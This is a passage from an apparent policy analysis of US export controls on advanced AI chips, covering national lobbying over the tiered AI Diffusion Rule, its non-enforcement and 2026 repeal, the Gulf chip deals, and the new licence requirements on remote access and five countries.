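Polish ministers also sought a decision from the new administration. Gawkowski spoke to Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. In March, according to a Reuters report carried by Froggyweb, Standerski called the talks with Trump's officials "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of Poland reaching the top tier. He expected consultations to last until 15 May. His letters to parliament had described the rule as a draft, but BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which is already law while the agency collects comments. The comment period was due to end on the day companies had to start complying, so the limits could have taken effect even if Poland had made its full case.

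In early April, Parmelin's officials confirmed that Switzerland had hired Akin Gump, a large American law and lobbying firm, to win full access to US AI chips. He had earlier called the American decision a "self-goal", arguing that the United States benefits from Swiss research done on its chips, and hoped that Washington would reconsider, Swissinfo reported. According to press reports cited in Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*, the contract also covered possible lobbying against Trump's new 31% tariff on Swiss goods.

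That combination made sense in the spring of 2025. Marek Wałkuski, a Polish radio correspondent in Washington, cited an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade negotiations. A government that believed this had less reason to study BIS's criteria and more reason to consider what else it could offer, such as lower tariffs or investment in the United States.

When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, Polish politicians competed for the credit. Sikorski said he had discussed the matter with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and was glad that Rubio had taken Poland's arguments into account. Gawkowski pointed to months of work by the government. Others credited a recent meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, the opposition's candidate for president, but Wałkuski dismissed that explanation, Polskie Radio reported. BIS abandoned the tiers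 for every country at once, so the outcome is poor evidence that any one of these efforts worked.

### China and the search for other suppliers

China objected immediately, although the rule changed little about its own access to chips, which BIS had already restricted. *Brussels addresses Trump* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that Beijing called the measure a flagrant violation of international trade rules. China's commerce ministry also accused the United States of interfering in other countries' normal trade with China. This accusation had some merit, given what approved status required of companies with Chinese partners or equipment.

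China also offered those countries help. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* noted that in the months before the rule, the Chinese foreign ministry had published a plan to help developing countries build AI infrastructure, train staff and develop models. The article still expected many governments to hesitate, because Chinese chips were weak and Washington was unlikely to grant a bigger allocation to a country that was visibly working with Beijing. It also raised the possibility that such a country could drop to the bottom tier. That risk was remote, since BIS could have moved a country there only by changing the rule or after the United States imposed an arms embargo, but it might still have influenced cautious governments.

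None of the Polish, Swiss or Israeli officials quoted above threatened to buy from Huawei. On 6 February, Poland's digital ministry announced a project to attract chip investors and increase the country's "technological sovereignty", according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). The project could not have produced substitutes for Nvidia's products for many years. Intel had already suspended its plans for a major chip plant in Poland.

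CSIS identified publishing model weights as an easier way to reduce dependence on Washington. The rule did not control published weights, so a middle-tier developer could avoid the export licence by releasing its own. This gave countries outside the top group another reason to favour open models, although it would have mattered only once their developers reached the rule's training-compute threshold.

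### India, Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The countries with the largest data-centre plans had more at stake than Poland or Switzerland. CSIS said Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and that the ambitions of India, Indonesia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also depended on more computing power.

India addressed chip access as part of its wider relationship with Washington. On 13 February, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi issued a joint statement promising cooperation on data centres and access to AI processors, along with the controls needed to protect the technology. This was close to the exchange BIS had in mind when it wrote about government assurances. However, the statement contained no specific Indian commitment on export controls, and India stayed in the middle tier.

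Malaysia's government spoke more directly about enforcement. In March the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked Malaysia to track shipments of Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached their intended data centres. He planned to tighten Malaysian rules. The request concerned smuggling to China, and he did not present the plan as a way to move up a tier. In Singapore, prosecutors used existing fraud law to bring the server case that Anthropic cited in its comments to BIS.

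Exports of advanced US chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, so both countries already had experience negotiating for chips. Both reached new agreements with the United States after it withdrew the rule.

A government's public silence is weak evidence that it accepted the rule's terms. Some governments, as in much of Africa and Latin America, had no plans for a large data centre and so had little to protest about. Others may have preferred to object privately through their embassies or leave Nvidia and Oracle to argue against the rule.

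### Did any country change its rules to move up?

On 2 April 2025, the Swiss Federal Council announced new controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, to take effect on 1 May (*Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods*, 2025). They covered quantum computers and, according to Baker McKenzie, computers with advanced integrated circuits. Such controls would have helped Switzerland meet BIS's first criterion for the top tier, that a country take measures against diversion.

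The Swiss government commissioned the changes on 13 December 2024, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Export controls* (2024). That was a month before the US rule, which weakens the case that the tiers caused them. The government said it wanted to catch up with trading partners that had adopted national control lists while the multilateral system was blocked.

The tiers may still have affected the timing of the Swiss list. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), which covers export controls, gave the end of 2025 as the deadline for drawing it up, and officials finished in March. A Reuters report by Williams quoted the government as saying that the change would ensure Swiss industry and research "have access to the relevant technologies". Parmelin's officials were lobbying for access to chips at the time, so the rule may have given them a reason to hurry. But the phrase could equally refer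 to quantum equipment from the Netherlands, and officials may have finished early because they were largely following existing lists from elsewhere.

Israel was considering new rules but had not adopted them. Globes reported that finance ministry officials were discussing the necessary arrangements in February. Elad Dvir, head of the defence ministry's AI branch, told Israel's parliament that the ministry was speeding up purchases to get ahead of the restrictions. Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* also reported the faster buying, and talks between Israel and the United States. BIS gave companies four months to prepare, which unintentionally let an ally stockpile legally, much as Anthropic feared Chinese companies would do during a pause.

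Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska, a Polish member of parliament, asked her government whether the digital ministry had prepared any control and transparency mechanisms to present to the Americans as a guarantee. Standerski's reply of 9 March described more meetings and a comment to BIS by 15 May, but named no such mechanism. Poland had little to gain from one. It wanted to move into the top tier, which assurances would not have achieved. They could at most have doubled its allocation, of which it expected to use a small part.

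Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, two months after BIS announced the end of the rule.

There is no clear case of a state changing its law to earn a better position before May 2025. This is limited evidence about whether tiers lead states to change their laws, because four months was very little time. The Swiss amendment was fairly simple, and the government made it without a new act of parliament, but it still took 139 days from the instruction to entry into force. If another government had started the same process on the day BIS announced its rule, the new controls would have taken effect on 1 June, after the rule had ended. Passing a new law, as Poland would have had to do on high-risk suppliers, usually takes longer.

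Governments also had good reason to wait. The Trump administration had not decided whether to keep the rule, and BIS offered no procedure for promotion and no model text for assurances. A minister who took a political risk to introduce new controls in March could not have known whether they would satisfy BIS or whether the US government would still want them in June.

The public record is also weighted towards countries that did not need many more chips. Poland and Switzerland wanted the status and long-term security of the top tier, while BIS's main inducement was a larger supply of chips over three years. Testing that inducement would have required a government that had used up its allocation and had a large data centre waiting for chips. The nearest case is G42's break with its Chinese partners, but G42 was a company that still needed a licence, and officials were enforcing the rules it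 faced.

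## May 2025 to autumn 2026: non-enforcement and country-by-country deals

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced the decision that other governments had been waiting for: it was abandoning the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a BIS press release, argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS's head, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The agency planned to make the rescission formal in a later regulation and to issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

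BIS had thus adopted Poland and Switzerland's complaint. It also faced pressure at home. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block from the weeks after the announcement, seven Republican senators had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April asking him to withdraw the rule and warning that it would drive countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

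### Who still needed a licence

Baker McKenzie concluded that, for practical purposes, the announcement restored the controls that had applied before January 2025. Companies from middle-tier countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia could again buy any number of chips without a licence. Buyers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, also in the middle tier, still needed one, as they had since 2023, and so did companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world.

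The law firm also understood that the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions had lapsed along with its restrictions. A Saudi university that could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception would therefore have to apply for a licence. Buyers like this one had been better off with second-tier status.

The change left Washington with little to offer Poland, which no longer needed its permission. Washington kept its bargaining power over the Gulf states, which had some of the world's largest data-centre plans and the money to pay for them. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that the replacement policy might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way.

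### The guidance of 13 May

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. One concerned Chinese chips, which Nvidia and Oracle had predicted middle-tier buyers would choose instead. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that advanced Chinese chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend, had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item under US jurisdiction if they know that someone has violated the controls in connection with it. A Malaysian company that installed Ascend chips therefore risked American penalties even if it had never dealt with an American supplier. BIS promised not to pursue companies that obtained a chip only to test or dismantle it.

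BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted that BIS issued an updated press release within days. The current version warns only of "risks". Even this milder guidance applied more broadly than the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required companies to give up their dependence on Chinese chips only if they wanted approved status, which let them buy American chips in large numbers. The guidance discouraged every company from using Chinese chips and offered nothing in return.

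In a policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) said that a seller might need a licence to supply a cloud provider, but only if it knew both that the provider would train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Renting chips to a Chinese online retailer remained legal in most cases. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for training models that might support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

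The remaining document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), told sellers how to spot smuggling. It listed 11 warning signs, among them:

- a customer that had bought no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022;
- a large order for delivery to a home address;
- a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power, cooling or space for the chips;
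- a cloud provider that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China.

BIS also recommended closer scrutiny of data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, enough for about 7,000 H100s. It called site visits or outside audits a best practice. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required approved companies to undergo a yearly audit and admit American inspectors. The guidance instead left most of the checking to sellers, who have a financial interest in completing the sale.

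Lawyers disagreed about how much of this was new. Jenner & Block thought the documents largely restated existing policy, while Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described additional duties to investigate customers. Jenner & Block was closer to the law, because BIS based its warnings on existing controls. But a seller that ignored a published warning sign would find it harder to plead ignorance.

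### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS did not repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the 18 months before that, the Code of Federal Regulations still required a licence to send an advanced chip almost anywhere, subject to the rule's exceptions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement, a press release, was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to reject it. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, about a year after the announcement.

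The Commerce Department argued that it had only announced the start of a process. GAO accepted this for the rescission, because the department had not yet taken any formal steps to repeal the rule, but not for the decision to stop enforcing it. An agency may decide which violations to pursue first, but BIS had told its staff to disregard the whole rule for everyone, with no end date. GAO contrasted this with the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for missed student-loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, whereas BIS was acting as if the chip exporters' obligations had disappeared. The Commerce Department had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the decision as purely internal.

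GAO concluded that the department should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Warren had the opinion printed in the Senate's official record on 18 May (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). BIS still restated its enforcement policy in July 2026 and continued to apply only the older licence requirements.

Companies had to decide how far to rely on that policy. Suppose a seller shipped 20,000 H100s to a Polish cloud company in June 2025 without the licence that the regulations still required. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a different administration could in theory prosecute the seller as late as June 2030. The seller would have a good defence, since it had relied on a public announcement by the responsible agency. Pillsbury still advised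 exporters to keep assessing their transactions against the rule. It also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which could create liability for companies that later serviced or financed the chips.

### Chinese subsidiaries and the unrepealed text

The most serious confusion concerned Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply them with advanced chips in any country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from a separate section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, an exporter could reasonably ask whether BIS had also suspended the older control. If so, ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

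BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that non-enforcement covered only what the 2025 rule had added, so these sales still needed a licence. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that the Commerce Department had created. One unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported while it was open. BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing law, and Baker McKenzie had read the law the same way in 2025, so careful exporters may never have used the loophole. BIS still left a central part of its China policy in doubt for a year, which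 it could have avoided by promptly repealing the rule and moving the older control back to its own section.

### The Gulf agreements of 2025

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS abandoned the rule. Nvidia announced there that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, in AI and many other industries.

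Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That would be enough to run about 3.6 million H100s at 1,400 watts each, more than 70 times the allocation the UAE would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese holdings to get chips under the previous administration. The rest would go to American companies building in the UAE.

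The UAE made two main promises, according to the White House. It would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of technology. The second promise resembled the government assurances BIS had asked for in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule had no equivalent to the matching investment.

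The announcements did not themselves permit any shipments, since exports to both countries still needed licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. It required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions, which it did not publish.

These authorisations were much smaller than the plans announced in May. G42's was about a third of the annual share Reuters had reported for it. By CSIS's conversion, however, 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the country allocation in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have allowed an approved national company 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 120,000 in early 2026. G42 therefore got slightly more by negotiation than the rule would have allowed it even if BIS had approved it.

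An authorisation also sets only an upper limit on chip deliveries. When BIS changed the UAE's status in July 2026, it gave no figure for chips delivered. It reported that the country had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, but did not state how much the country had invested.

### The UAE's new status in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the list of countries that qualify for the most generous exceptions to US licence requirements. The regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also removed the country from two groups that face stricter controls, one for chemical and biological items and the other for missile technology.

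The UAE was an unusual addition to group A:5 because it belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. BIS cited the UAE's own controls, which it called a regional model, and the presence of an American export control officer in the country. It also cited the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner, its investments in the United States and its help during Operation Epic Fury, a US military operation. BIS's accompanying press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), tied access to AI chips to the May 2025 framework and its matching investments.

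Group A:5 status would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, given how BIS was enforcing the rules. BIS therefore wrote a special provision to keep it for the UAE, with exemptions for recipients on a published list:

| Recipient | Access to AI chips without a licence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives further notice |
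| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies not on the list | No | Not applicable |

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' commentary *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) observed that BIS had switched from trusting a state to vetting individual recipients. The UAE's new status does not help a UAE company obtain AI chips if it is not on the list of vetted recipients. Such a company is worse off than it would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which had an exception for small orders.

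BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, when their status expires, they will have to apply again to keep it. BIS did not define a US company, as Squire Patton Boggs noted, so it is unclear whether the two firms would need American owners, a new headquarters or only an American legal entity. The condition gives the UAE's most important AI companies a reason to become American, even though the UAE wants an AI industry of its own.

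Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The timetable is clearer than the one BIS offered national applicants under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the criteria are vaguer. BIS will weigh national security and foreign policy case by case, considering the applicant's ability to comply and its record.

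BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. That figure is a poor guide to the change's importance, because a single application can cover thousands of chips and the new rule does not limit how many an approved recipient may buy.

The July rule did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment. It left Humain under the ordinary licence requirement, although the two Gulf states had made comparable announcements in 2025 and their leading companies had received identical authorisations that November.

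### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

The administration also bargained over sales to the bottom tier. In early December 2025, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same rated computing power as the H100 and more memory, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the government carried this out by placing a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the United States, and BIS agreed to consider applications to export them from there to China case by case.

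At the H100's price of about $25,000, the government's share would be $6,250 a chip. Nvidia could absorb this or pass it on to the Chinese buyer. Either way, the payment does not stop the Chinese military from using the chips, so any protection has to come from vetting customers.

### Replacement rules that never took effect

In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with something "much simpler", as quoted by Jenner & Block. Three attempts at a replacement became public before the November 2026 rule.

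In July 2025, Bloomberg reported a draft rule that would have required licences for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop smuggling to China. It would also have formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not publish it. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement later that month. The timing suggests the threat of American controls had some influence, but Malaysia had been planning stricter rules since March.

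The next attempt, in March 2026, returned to tiers. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* describes a tiered licensing structure for advanced chips, which it says the department revoked a little over a week later after objections from the American AI industry. "Revoked" is probably too strong, because the proposal seems never to have become law. Two months later, GAO still knew of no formal step to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The quick retreat suggests that industry had objected to country tiers themselves, not only to the Biden administration's version.

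By August 2026 the department had a narrower plan. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by The Information, wrote that the plan would restrict Chinese companies' use of chips through remote servers in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Officials could show a draft to trade groups as early as September, but there were doubts about whether the department had the authority to regulate remote access. The rule that BIS issued in November kept this idea, with a control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and also included licence requirements for Thailand, Singapore and three other countries.

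Jenner & Block had listed four possible replacements in 2025, and noted that the administration could combine them:

| Possibility listed in 2025 | Position by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A stricter worldwide licence requirement without tiers | Not adopted |
| No exceptions for small orders | The exception lapsed with the rest of the rule, which mattered only where a licence was still necessary |
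| Controls on Southeast Asia or other smuggling hotspots | Drafted in 2025 and adopted in a different form in November 2026 |
| Direct negotiations with individual governments | The main approach from May 2025 |

The law firm's forecast was good, although its list was so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong. The firm did not foresee that BIS would take 18 months to repeal the rule, or that a negotiated deal would lead to a permanent change in one country's status.

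### Tiers and deals compared

The AI Diffusion Rule was more transparent about quantities and duties than the deals that followed. A company in Kenya could look up its country's allocation, the limit for an approved company in each quarter and the 19 paragraphs of conditions, although BIS did not disclose its reasoning for the country lists. For the Gulf deals, the public learned the most important number, 500,000 chips a year, from a news report, and the security conditions of November 2025 remained private. The July 2026 regulation improved on this by naming the approved recipients, but it contains no quantities, and another government could not use it to work out how to get the same status.

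The tiers also treated middle-tier countries alike, at least on paper. Equal allocations were crude but left no room for favouritism within the group. Under the deals, a country's access depends on what it can offer and how much Washington wants it. The UAE could offer investment, military cooperation and a site for American data centres, and few other governments could offer all three. Companies were treated unequally too, since the UAE list sets an expiry date for the listings of its two Emirati firms but not for those of its eight American firms.

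However, American companies had an advantage under both systems. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, universal status would have given their cloud businesses easier terms than local companies would have had. Reuters reported that the 2025 UAE agreement reserved four fifths of the chips for American companies. A government that wanted a domestic AI industry had reason to be dissatisfied with either arrangement.

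Security requirements are harder to compare. The AI Diffusion Rule had a published system of audits, reports and inspections for approved companies. The July 2026 rule places no such duties on companies for being on the UAE list, although exporters must still follow the general bans on military-intelligence and weapons uses. G42 may have accepted equally strict terms in private. If so, American officials can enforce them, but other buyers, allied governments and Congress have no published standard for judging whether they are adequate.

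Negotiation may have produced better security in one respect. BIS never told governments what assurances it wanted under the AI Diffusion Rule, and no government is known to have given any before May 2025. The UAE, by contrast, promised to align its regulations with American ones, and BIS later cited the country's export controls as a reason for upgrading it. But BIS was justifying its own decision, and the UAE had been developing those controls with American help for years. BIS also listed defence cooperation and investment as reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much the promise of chips contributed.

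The two systems also differed in what they cost the recipient. An approved company under the AI Diffusion Rule would have paid mainly for compliance, and most of that spending would have reduced the risk of theft or diversion. Under the 2025 framework, the UAE has to invest in American data centres on at least the same scale as its own, which roughly doubles the capital it needs, though it may earn a return. This investment also serves the Biden administration's aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States, by funding more of them there instead of capping those abroad. But it does not protect chips in Abu Dhabi from theft or diversion, and a poorer country with the same security could not afford the terms.

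Recipients had little protection against a change of policy under either system. BIS could amend the AI Diffusion Rule without consulting them, and dropped it after four months. The UAE's new status is also an administrative decision, and Squire Patton Boggs warned that the United States could revise it quickly at any time. The UAE's best protection is that American companies have their own data centres there and would lobby against a cut in supply. Poland and Switzerland did not have this advantage to the same degree in 2025.

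## November 2026: formal repeal and new licence requirements for five countries

On 16 November 2026, BIS released the rule that formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect three days later, on publication in the Federal Register (91 FR 74970). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) mainly adds a licence requirement for chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies will use remotely. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) where it used to write AI, but the new term refers to the same chips.

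In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. BIS did not explain why other government bodies had written an export control.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

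BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, and with it the country allocations, the small-order exception and the exception for top-tier buyers. It also removed the control on model weights, so a developer no longer has to count training operations before sending an unpublished model abroad.

For most countries in the old middle tier, the repeal only made the written law match what BIS had been enforcing since May 2025. That included the older licence requirement for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

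Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the exception for private companies that receive chips for development, manufacture or storage. The exception has become more important for Malaysia, which packages chips for export, because a Malaysian-owned packaging plant might otherwise need a licence to receive the chips it works on.

BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It needs that reach for the control on remote access, because many of the chips go straight from Taiwan to data centres in other countries.

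### Licences for five countries

BIS's only stated reason for choosing the five countries was that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a risk it elsewhere called "unacceptable". It gave no figures to support either description. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were unsurprising choices, since officials and journalists had been tracing smuggled chips through Southeast Asia for well over a year. Days before the announcement, press reports accused Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of passing more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

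The reason for Brazil's inclusion is less clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why the country is on the list, and gives as the most likely reason a data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If that is right, the US government was worried about Chinese use of chips inside Brazil, which is a different problem from smuggling them out.

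The requirement does not apply to chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Suppose an American, a Malaysian and a German company each want 5,000 H100s for data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The American company can get them without a licence. The Malaysian company needs one, and so does the German company, even though Germany was in the top tier in 2025 and BIS does not require a licence for the same chips in Munich.

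BIS required a licence for new orders from the day of publication, but gave goods already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms, subject to conditions.

The commerce secretary can add further countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It said the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for the country in US export regulations. Foreign companies and individuals involved could end up on the Entity List or face temporary export bans. The new rule's summary does not repeat BIS's 2025 offer of a larger allocation for governments that gave assurances.

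### How the remote-access control works

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. In its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. The customer receives no goods and downloads no controlled software, so no export takes place.

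BIS placed the new requirement on the chips, without reversing that opinion outright. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS may have chosen this approach because of doubts, reported in August, about whether the Commerce Department had authority over remote access. The department's authority over shipments of chips is much better established.

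In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The requirement also covers indirect access, so selling through an intermediary does not avoid it.

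The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what one middle-tier buyer could have imported each year under the small-order exception of 2025. These chips would need roughly one megawatt of data-centre capacity, at 1,400 watts each including cooling and other equipment. Running at their theoretical peak, they would take more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled training. The new limit is therefore far below the training scale that concerned BIS in 2025. BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them.

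TPP measures computing speed, not how long the chips are used. As the threshold is written, a Chinese customer that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets about 46 times as much computation.

BIS dealt with several ways around the control:

- **Linked data centres.** An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two sites that work as one. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
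- **Changes of use after sale.** A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change. The duty falls on the owner, operator or other party responsible, even if it had no part in the original purchase.
- **Foreign-made servers.** US regulations normally exempt a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content. That exemption does not apply here, so a covered American chip stays under the control when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

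A gap remains for customers that rent from many providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the threshold. It would have trouble training one large model on 7,000 chips in ten separate places, but it could use the chips to answer requests from the public.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the programs that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. It argued that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption protects a good deal of ordinary business but makes the control harder to apply. A cloud company can measure how many chips ByteDance rents, but the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and to use the exemption the cloud company has to find out which ByteDance is doing.

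The TikTok project in Brazil shows how the two new requirements overlap. If a Brazilian company owns the data centre and TikTok uses it only to recommend videos, the remote-access control does not apply, but the owner still needs a licence for its chips because they are going to Brazil.

### Existing services

A data centre that was already providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The operator must hold the licence by then, and BIS decides each case individually, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials are slow.

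Continuing an existing service involves no new shipment, which may be why BIS threatened the operator's future supplies.

Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider shows how much BIS has changed its policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would largely have allowed the deal, which gave Tencent access to about 45 times as much computing power as the new threshold. The provider now needs a licence to continue if the chips are in one data centre or a linked group, unless Tencent uses them only for recommendations.

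Morrison Foerster also warned that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. Those assertions matter to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion and assumed that anything they did before November 2026 was lawful.

### Chips designed outside the United States

The new rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Factories that make or package advanced chips already had to presume that a customer's design was a controlled AI chip unless the customer or the factory could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a licence. The rule's wording appears to include the five newly listed countries.

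CSIS predicted in 2025 that excluded countries might design their own chips to depend less on Washington. A company in Singapore or Brazil can still do that, but it may now need approval from American officials to have the chips made at an advanced factory in Taiwan or South Korea.

### The five governments respond

Four of the five governments belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose leaders were meeting in Manila that week. They responded quickly, mostly by talking about enforcement.

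Singapore made the most specific offer. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could help American officials check how companies there use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). It had already done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents. Wong added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against companies that broke its own laws or used the country to get around those controls.

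Wong's government was concerned about local companies and data centres. He was not very worried about the chips for which Singapore is best known, most of which go straight to other countries. According to figures from 2025, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there. On the same day, digital minister Josephine Teo met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. In a more cautious joint statement, quoted in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies.

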